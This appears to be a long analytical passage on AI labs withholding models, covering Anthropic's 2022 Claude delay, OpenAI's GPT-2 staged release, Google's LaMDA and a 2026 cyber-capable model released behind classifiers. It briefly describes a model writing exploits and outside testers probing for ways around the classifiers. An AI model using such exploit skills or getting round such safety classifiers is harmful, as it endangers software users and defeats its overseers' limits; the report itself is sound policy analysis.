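Amodei gave his fullest account on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. The transcript, The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), is dated February 24, the day Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. Kamath had suggested that people distrust executives who claim to be doing good. Amodei asked him to judge the company by its actions and gave Claude as his first example.

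Amodei said Anthropic had held the model back because it worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. According to NDTV's report on the interview, other companies might have felt pressure to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Anthropic waited until another company released a chatbot, decided the race had started anyway, and released its own. Amodei said "the world probably gained a few months". He called the decision very expensive commercially, because Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

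The estimate of a few months is the company's own, and Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at it. A year earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he had said the release was delayed by "roughly six months". The six months are a step delay, while the few months are his estimate of how much time the world gained from it. The two figures are at least consistent, since Anthropic kept holding Claude back for some time after ChatGPT came out.

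### The delay in months

Because the model already existed, holding it back could only delay public access to a chatbot of that quality, and with it the start of the public race. The delay in public access ended on November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

If Anthropic could have launched Claude as soon as it had a working version, the public waited nine months longer than necessary counting from the end of February, six months counting from the end of spring on June 1, or three months counting from September 1.

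But Anthropic could not have launched immediately. Brown says the company lacked the "serving infrastructure", meaning the computers and software needed to answer many users at once. Anthropic released Claude 104 days after ChatGPT showed that people wanted chatbots, even though it had already had the model for months. As a rough estimate, the table assumes that a launch in 2022 would also have taken 104 days to prepare.

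| Anthropic starts preparing | Claude could have launched | Step delay | Longest delay to public access | Highest pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2022 | mid-June 2022 | 9.0 months | 5.6 months | 62% |
| June 1, 2022 | mid-September 2022 | 6.0 months | 2.6 months | 43% |
| September 1, 2022 | mid-December 2022 | 3.0 months | none | 0% |

The middle row gives a step delay of six months, the same as Amodei's figure. In that case, the public got such a chatbot at most about two and a half months later than it could have. The largest plausible delay is between five and six months, and it holds only if the earliest date anyone has given for a working Claude is right. "A few months" therefore reasonably describes the upper limit, but Amodei offered it as the probable result.

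The preparation time could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic may have worked faster in the winter of 2022 than it would have without a competitor to catch up with, or it may have delayed partly by choice. The table also assumes ChatGPT was as good as Claude. If Claude was still slightly better in March 2023, as the company's post seems to imply, the public waited the full step delay for that small improvement. Even then, November 30, when ChatGPT was released, is the relevant date for the arms race that worried Amodei.

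### When the public race began

ChatGPT changed the industry quickly. It had a million users within five days, and Google declared a "code red", according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Roose reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its launch and that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a similar product. The AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* judged that the release probably pushed other companies to deploy their models. It quoted the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, who called the result "toxic competition". A press reconstruction quoted in New Savanna's *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023) found that within a year the large companies had prioritized products and set worries about safety aside, at least for the moment.

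Amodei's estimate holds only if Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT a few months sooner. That is far from certain, because even the people who built ChatGPT did not expect its effect. On the eve of the launch, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Employees bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes.

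They had reasons for their low expectations. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released a few months earlier, had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Releasing a public chatbot was evidently not enough to start a race. People also had to hear about it, like it and be able to use it for free, and the company had to keep it running.

Claude might have met the first condition. The others would have been hard to meet for a small company that few people outside the field had heard of. Even OpenAI often ran out of processing power after the launch, and Roose reported that each conversation cost it several cents, which probably added up to millions of dollars a week. If Anthropic had launched a paid service for software developers in September 2022, it might have won admirers among programmers without causing a code red at Google. In that case, holding Claude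 back gained the world little or nothing.

Amodei claims that holding Claude back in 2022 gave the world time and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Both claims are probably true if Claude would have been a hit. If it would have been a modest product with a waiting list, the company gave up much less than he suggests.

### When the money arrived

Investors reacted almost as fast as users. By early February 2023 OpenAI had reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, ten times the size of their first deal in 2019. WRAL TechWire cited a report that Google had invested almost $400 million in Anthropic. Within months, Anthropic was funding its next models with money attracted by the race it had tried not to start.

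Investors had already begun to fund the field before ChatGPT. In October 2022 Stability AI, which makes an image generator, raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. But that is small next to Microsoft's deal, and the journalist Karen Hao argues in her book on OpenAI that ChatGPT was the turning point. By her account, researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had wanted to build much larger language models since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but their executives refused to fund work on that scale until ChatGPT showed there was a market.

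If Hao is right, a successful public chatbot in September 2022 could have brought the large investments forward by about two and a half months. This is the strongest argument that the decision mattered beyond public access, because money pays for the chips and staff needed to build stronger models. Those models would probably have arrived less than two and a half months sooner, because companies need more than a few weeks to build a data centre and some delays would have been the same with or without an earlier release.

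### When stronger models were trained

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a Claude launch in mid-September would have come too late to affect its training. Even in June, OpenAI's work on the model was far advanced. Holding Claude back therefore did not delay the training of GPT-4, the strongest model of the following year.

Releasing a chatbot can still help a company improve a later model after that model's main training. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts, and the finished version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on one internal test for invented facts and 29 points higher on another. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT's data. But a company that releases a chatbot learns things it can use in its next model, and Anthropic gave up some of that learning by waiting.

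The months may have mattered more for GPT-4's safety testing. From August, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. The early version could help people plan attacks or find sellers of illegal goods. OpenAI reduced these problems before release, but it says many risks remained. If a rival had released a hit product in September, OpenAI might have cut this work short.

OpenAI's later behavior makes this less likely. After ChatGPT set off the race, OpenAI was under at least as much pressure as a Claude release would have created. It still spent another three and a half months on GPT-4 and released it in March 2023, about when it had planned to.

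The value of the extra time also depends on what researchers could do with it. Anthropic used Claude for safety research during those months. But if Amodei is right that models were still too weak in 2023 for a slowdown to help much, a few months in 2022 would have helped even less.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

So far the calculation has taken November 30 as a fixed date. OpenAI may have chosen that date partly because of Claude.

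For most of 2022, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, together with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then its executives changed their minds. According to Roose, who relied on three people with knowledge of the company, some of them worried that rivals might upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots first. They also thought an early release would bring in feedback to improve the new model. OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved version of GPT-3 and released it thirteen days after telling its staff of the plan.

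Roose didn't say which rivals the executives had in mind. They could have meant Google, which also had unreleased chatbots. But The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

A stronger version of the claim comes from an online discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 post. One commenter wrote that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. Their best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been very impressed. They gave this only about a 30 percent chance because there were many possible hypotheses.

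Roose's account is evidence against the strongest form of the claim. OpenAI already had a chatbot and a plan to release one, so Claude cannot have given it the idea in November. The rumours could still have changed the date. Without them, OpenAI might have kept to its plan and released its first popular chatbot with GPT-4. ChatGPT came out three and a half months before GPT-4, so fear of rivals could have brought the race forward by roughly that much at most.

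Whether this cancels out Anthropic's restraint depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Compared with releasing Claude in September 2022, holding it back still delayed the race by up to two and a half months, even if rumours made OpenAI hurry. Compared with never building Claude, or keeping it completely secret, what Anthropic did sped up the race by up to three and a half months if rumours about Claude were the only reason for the early launch. Multiplying that by the commenter's 30 percent gives an expected speed-up of about one month.

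Others in the same discussion disagreed about how much credit Anthropic deserved. One participant argued that Anthropic could have both put pressure on OpenAI and shown real restraint, and that OpenAI was responsible for its own decision to launch. This participant ranked a lab's options by how much they speed up the field. Building nothing speeds it up least, followed by building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating it, and releasing it. In 2022 Anthropic was in the middle of that list. Someone else cautioned that a choice can be very bad even if other options would have been worse.

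A lab that withholds a model to avoid a race therefore also has to stop people from talking about it. Anthropic had let outsiders use Claude in Slack, which was a sensible way to learn how the model behaved but made it harder to keep secret.

### Caution, capacity or reputation

Anthropic may have just been careful with a new technology. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company wasn't sure of the model's safety properties, and any responsible developer tests a model before releasing it. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after training it, slightly longer than the six months Amodei claims for Claude. People don't generally describe OpenAI's delay as a sacrifice, so the length of Anthropic's delay alone can't show that it did anything unusual.

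But the companies' intentions differed. OpenAI always meant to release GPT-4 and was preparing to do so. Brown says Anthropic did not know whether it wanted to launch Claude as a product, or whether doing so would be good for the world. He also admits that the founders hadn't thought very hard about how the company would have a good effect.

His remarks about infrastructure suggest that Anthropic couldn't have launched Claude properly even if it had wanted to. It also had no clear business plan. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Amodei says that when the company started, its founders had no idea how they would make money. These practical problems could explain why Anthropic didn't release Claude, even without a moral reason.

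But Brown also explains that Anthropic put off building the infrastructure because it was unsure about launching, and he now thinks the company hesitated for too long. The lack of capacity was therefore partly a result of the same reluctance that Amodei describes. The lack of capacity makes the delay shorter than the dates suggest, which the table allows for, but it doesn't show that the reluctance was made up.

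It is harder to rule out that concern for reputation shapes how the company tells the story. Its account has become more definite over the years. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote only that it had put safety research ahead of deployment. By early 2025 Amodei was saying that people at Anthropic "weren't sure" they wanted to start a race, and that waiting had real commercial consequences. In 2026 he said the company had been worried about starting one, and that waiting had probably gained the world a few months. He tells the story to show that Anthropic can be trusted, and it helps the company with customers, recruits and governments.

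However, Anthropic gave the core of this account before anyone knew how valuable a lead in chatbots would become, so it is not a late invention. Anthropic published the 2023 post six days before it released Claude. It mentioned the decision in a paragraph about not wanting to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and said that it tries to be careful about demonstrating what its best models can do.

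At least one group of outside researchers also took the delay seriously. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on costly signals, which are statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it doesn't keep its word. The report treats the delay as an "installment cost", meaning one that the sender continues to bear in the future. It contrasts Anthropic's patience with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison reportedly annoyed Altman.

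A signal can change what rivals do only if they receive it in time. Anthropic explained its decision in March 2023, when the race had already begun. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's executives had apparently heard that competitors might release chatbots, and Anthropic had not publicly promised to wait. If Anthropic had announced that it had a strong chatbot and would not be the first to release one, OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry. But the announcement would also have shown everybody that such a chatbot was possible, which might have been enough to start the race.

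### What Anthropic had told people

The 2022 decision is also part of a dispute about whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier. Several people who dealt with the company in its early years, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, understood that it would not push AI capabilities forward. The writer Gwern Branwen says he had a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or near the frontier for its research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.

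Anthropic employees remember it differently. One, who joined in 2023, has said that colleagues only shared general thoughts about strategy, and that it was always clear, at least to him, that these weren't commitments. Others reportedly said that staying behind may have been the company's priority in practice for a while, without ever being a formal policy. When another participant in the argument cited an unnamed colleague of the first employee as saying that the idea was widespread in 2022, the employee replied that the colleague had also meant general thoughts about strategy.

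The written record supports a weaker commitment than the investors remember. The March 2023 post never promises to release only second-best models. It says that Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress, and that the company must make every effort to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. But the same passage warns that too much caution would leave safety researchers working with models far behind the frontier.

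For about a year after that, Anthropic behaved as if it had made the promise. It released the first Claude after ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' models. People who believed Anthropic had made a promise felt the company had broken it, and some employees were puzzled that anyone had believed this. Anthropic has since set records on Epoch's index, and in the 2026 interview Amodei said the company's stated goal was to "stay on the frontier of the technology".

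Amodei also told Kamath that Anthropic tries not to make too many promises and to keep the ones it makes. That may accurately describe its formal commitments up to that point, but it doesn't settle what he led investors to expect in private. If he gave them a firm assurance, they have reason to discount the next one. If he only described a strategy, the 2022 decision was never evidence that the company would hold back again once it had a product, customers and a chance to lead. He called the situation in 2022 "kind of a one-time overhang", meaning that unreleased capability had built up and a single launch could release it.

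## GPT-2 and Google's chatbots: models withheld before ChatGPT

OpenAI and Google both kept language models from the public before Anthropic did. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and Google kept its conversational models private from 2020 until early 2023. These models are very weak by the standards of 2026, but we know how both cases ended, including when another developer released a comparable model. We can therefore estimate what each lab's restraint achieved with less guesswork than for a recent model.

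### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and found that it could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and published a paper on how it worked, but released only a much smaller version of the model. Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, were among those who signed the announcement.

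OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. We can check how much time the decision gained.

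In May the company adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last column shows how credible people found each version's writing, out of 10, in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility |
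|---|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2019 | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August 20, 2019 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November 5, 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the release of the full GPT-2 model on the day it happened, 264 days after the announcement. The version released in August was already almost as convincing, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the small difference as one reason for releasing the full model.

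### Two students and $50,000 of computing

OpenAI had withheld the full model, its training code and its training text. But it explained in its announcement how to collect similar text. OpenAI had taken web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. The model was a large transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

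Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students at Brown University, followed this recipe. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), they gathered popular pages linked on Reddit, removed duplicates and made sure most of the text was in English. They adapted training code from Grover, a similar model by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They released the result, OpenGPT-2, online on August 22, 2019. Wired reported in *OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway* (2019) that they had used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google.

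Two days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had noted that nobody had yet released a model the size of the full GPT-2. Gwern Branwen's newsletter *August 2019 News* (2019) listed both events together. In the students' own tests, their model did about as well as OpenAI's on most standard measures.

No public model therefore matched the largest GPT-2 for 189 days, a little over six months. OpenAI withheld it for 264 days, so the pass-through for public access was about 72 percent. The last 75 days of the staged release did almost nothing to restrict anyone who could download the students' version.

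If the two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, had done nothing, the public would have waited only about 20 days longer for a model of similar size. The software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on September 11, and Google released T5, whose largest version had 11 billion, in October.

None of this slowed the frontier, and other labs could use OpenAI's paper to build on the work. By August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, although Branwen noted that it overfitted, or learned its training text too closely. OpenAI had also anticipated this, writing in February that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

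### How far cheap rebuilding goes

When a lab withholds a model but publishes the method, the delay lasts until someone else has the money and motivation to repeat the work. GPT-2 was cheap enough for students to reproduce with free computing credits. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was far more expensive to copy.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that Google's sister company DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of OpenAI publishing its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, but that nobody released an equally good model for download until Meta published OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. This shows that a published method is much less useful to outsiders when following it costs millions of dollars, and that a well-funded lab can have an equally good model long before the public does. It isn't a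 second test of withholding, because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 in the meantime.

The protection also weakens as training costs fall. Willison quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's January 2026 estimate that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a replication that costs $5 million today would cost about $130,000 in four years.

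A lab that withholds something needed to build a model can also prompt someone to make a free substitute, which then helps later developers. OpenAI did this unintentionally by withholding GPT-2's training text. Gokaslan and Cohen published their own collection, OpenWebText, along with their model, and other researchers adopted it because OpenAI never released the original. Facebook used it to train a model called RoBERTa, which OpenAI then used to build its own detector of GPT-2's writing. Brown University reports that in February 2023 people downloaded OpenWebText about 1.2 million times from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

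### What OpenAI learned about misuse and coordination

OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse throughout the nine months. They found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and much of the talk followed the press coverage in February and had faded by May. In November OpenAI still saw "no strong evidence of misuse".

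This comes from OpenAI's own monitoring, and skilled attackers don't usually explain their plans on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also found evidence that misuse was possible. It trained versions of GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and showed that they could produce propaganda for each.

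The lack of visible misuse could mean that the staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because misuse didn't noticeably increase after the students published their model. Clark seems to have reached a similar view about the timing. In a retrospective essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compares the decision to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

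Cohen, one of the critics of withholding the model, said in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that doing so slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models are the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had partly dealt with this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each version, including the one it was withholding, so that researchers could train a detector without having the model. But OpenAI's own detector, released in November, caught only about 95 percent of the full model's text, which OpenAI didn't consider accurate enough to use alone.

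In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Several developers had followed its example. Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2, Grover's developers initially withheld its largest versions, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations awkward because they required candour about unreleased systems, and it often wasn't clear whom to contact at another organisation.

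In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish it, because he thought the fears about it were exaggerated. After talking with OpenAI and others, he decided not to. He still didn't think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he expected that someone would eventually build a model that was, and he didn't want to teach labs that an outsider would undo any attempt at caution. Readers of the forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* debated his reasons. His model also turned out to be considerably weaker than OpenAI's, so the public lost little when he withheld it.

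Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work even on someone who has already announced a release. But persuading one developer achieves little when several groups have the same model. Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs two months later, after which it made no difference that others had agreed to wait.

### Meena and LaMDA

In January 2020, Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that could chat about almost anything. Human judges assessed whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena passed on 79 percent of replies, compared with 86 percent for humans and at most 56 percent for the other chatbots tested. Google published the method but did not release a public demonstration, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. It said it might release the model in the following months, but never did.

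Google presented LaMDA, Meena's successor, at its developer conference in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, and Google trained it further to avoid harmful replies and to check facts against outside sources. In August 2022 the company began letting small groups try it, but only in a few narrow exercises, such as asking it to break a goal into steps.

Google's stated reason for withholding its chatbots was safety throughout, though reporters later added other reasons. The Wall Street Journal's *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023) reported that years of internal disputes over AI had made the company wary, and that executives repeatedly refused to let the chatbot's creators show it to outsiders because it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In December 2022, CNBC reported that employees had asked at a staff meeting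 whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, answered that Google had similar technology but would suffer more than a start-up if its chatbot gave people wrong answers.

This last reason for caution is commercial. Billions of people rely on Google's search engine, and the advertisements beside the results bring in most of the company's revenue. A chatbot that invents facts would put users' trust at risk, and one that answers well might give people less reason to click on advertisements. A new company has no such business to protect. Large, established companies may therefore hold back longer than new ones, regardless of which are more careful about safety.

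### The researchers who left

Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project at Google, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined him. According to the Wall Street Journal, they wanted Google to let the public try the chatbot and to build it into the company's voice assistant. Pichai personally asked them to stay but didn't promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters and imitations of famous people.

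Character.AI's founders could not take Google's model with them when they left, but they knew how to build another. The company opened its chatbot to the public on September 16, 2022, about ten months after its founding and six months before Google released one. In March 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion.

The students who copied GPT-2 were outsiders who needed a published recipe and some free computing. Shazeer and De Freitas needed investors, but they probably had much less need for a published paper, because they had done the research themselves. Secrecy works well against outsiders who copy, but much less well against employees who resign. A long delay can make resignations more likely, since the people who most want to release a product have the most reason to leave. The remaining staff are then more cautious on average, and the lab loses some of its ability to catch up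 if it later decides to release.

In August 2024 Google rehired both men and licensed Character.AI's technology, reportedly paying about $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models.

### Google's reversal

Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to show more than 20 new AI products that year, had created a faster route through its safety and fairness reviews, and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Pichai announced the chatbot Bard on February 6. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google mostly had to turn an existing model into a product. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, the kind of damage Dean had warned about. Google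 still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared.

Counting from LaMDA's announcement in May 2021, Google held back a chatbot for about 22 months, and the public got ChatGPT after 18 of them. The pass-through was therefore at most 83 percent, and probably much lower. A delay of 18 months would also be far longer than any Anthropic could have achieved in 2022. But Google had shown only selected conversations when it announced LaMDA, and it would have needed time to make the model reliable and cheap enough for millions of users. ChatGPT also owed some of its success to training on human ratings of its answers, a method that OpenAI applied to its large models only later. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, the public might have treated it as a curiosity, and Google might soon have withdrawn it.

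As with GPT-2, the frontier kept advancing. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that it also withheld from the public.

### The least restrained lab sets the date

By late 2022 several labs were holding back chatbots. Anthropic had not released Claude, and DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September but kept it private.

| Developer | Chatbot | Known to exist by | Open to the public |
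|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA | May 2021 | March 21, 2023, as Bard |
| Anthropic | Claude | summer 2022 | March 14, 2023 |
| DeepMind | Sparrow | September 2022 | never |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | September 2022 | September 16, 2022 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | November 2022 | November 30, 2022 |

The public gets a capability from whichever lab has the earliest release date, and that date is the day the lab has the model ready plus the time it then waits:

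public date = the earliest of (ready date + waiting time) across all labs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab A has a chatbot ready in month 0 and waits 20 months to release it, B is ready in month 10 and waits 9, and C is ready in month 14 and waits 2. They would release in months 20, 19 and 16, so the public would first get a chatbot in month 16, from the lab that built it last. Doubling A's wait to 40 months would not change that date. If C waited five months longer, the date would move by only three months, because B would release in month 19. The waits at A and B still matter, since either lab could have released before month 16, but waiting beyond that month does not delay public access any further.

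Keeping a type of model private gets harder as more groups develop it. If six groups each have an 80 percent chance of withholding their model for a given period, and they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is only 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 53 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits of acting tends to decide for everyone. Labs can improve these odds by talking to one another, as OpenAI did in 2019, but a single group that isn't persuaded is enough to end the delay.

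Whether a release starts a race depends on who makes it. Character.AI, which was less restrained than OpenAI, opened its chatbot in mid-September 2022, 75 days before ChatGPT, yet Google did not declare an emergency until ChatGPT came out. Claude could have launched at the same time as Character.AI's chatbot if Anthropic had started preparing in June. Character.AI offered entertainment more than general help, so the comparison isn't exact, but Google's delayed reaction makes it less likely that another small company's chatbot would have set off the race that autumn.

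## Claude Mythos Preview: a leading model withheld in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic had also withheld the first Claude in 2022, but by 2026 it was at the front of the field and had many large customers, so the 2026 decision is better evidence of what a leading lab's restraint achieves.

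### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives cybersecurity as the reason for withholding Mythos Preview. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model could also write many exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix the flaws in it first.

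Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Google, one of Anthropic's closest rivals. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

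In the model's system card, Anthropic says its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it rates the catastrophic risks from the model as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the decision in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a lab had initially kept from the public entirely, though Google's chatbots and the first Claude had also been held back. Anthropic was worried about a much more specific danger than OpenAI was when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

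Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The count of flaws is the company's own. Each flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

### The June release

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity limits. Everyone else could buy Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It admits that the classifiers also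 catch harmless requests because it chose broad limits over a later release. The US government had both models withdrawn that June, but they later returned.

The public got a model of this class 63 days after the April announcement and 105 days after February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. But Fable 5 didn't give the public the cyberattack skill that had worried Anthropic. It made no progress on cyberattack tasks in the company's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the limits without finding one, although the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress toward one in a brief test.

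The limits were still in place on September 1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1. On October 6, Anthropic opened a larger programme that lets security professionals apply for versions with fewer limits. Ordinary customers therefore could not get the full capability from Anthropic for at least five months, but they could get it elsewhere once another company offered it. To estimate when that happened, we need to know how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

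### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, using a modified version of the method behind its general index.

That method gives each model a capability level *C* and each test a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In its simplest form, it assumes that

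expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*D* − *C*))

A model should score 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and close to 100 percent on a much easier one. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty levels that best fit all the known scores. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Epoch then plotted the models' levels by date and drew a straight trend line for the period since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its level about seven months before the trend line would have, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

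Epoch corrected for tests that include impossible tasks. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real software flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of them can be exploited in the way it requires. Epoch treated 65 percent as a perfect score and found that any maximum of 50 percent or more gave similar results. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, another new test called ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark that Anthropic created. Many of the other scores also come from developers' own reports, so the index is only partly independent of the companies it ranks.

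The seven months mostly measure skill at exploiting known flaws. Epoch is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding new ones. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview reported only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch thinks its advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

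### The case that it was level with GPT-5.5

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, had reached a much lower figure. It fitted a trend line to the best earlier scores on each cybersecurity test, measured how far each new model was ahead of that line, and pooled the results. Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend, and GPT-5.5 was about 1.4 months ahead. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months.

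Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 known software flaws. CyberGym is one of the few tests with enough past results for a reliable trend. The analysis also found Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of trend in general ability and about three months ahead on a hard programming test, though it may have memorised some of the programming answers. GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much for the same amount of text, so a user with a fixed budget might have got more out of it.

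### Two versions of one model

AISI tested both models, and its results account for much of the disagreement. It built two simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The attack on the first, a company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete the attack on the second network, which simulates industrial equipment.

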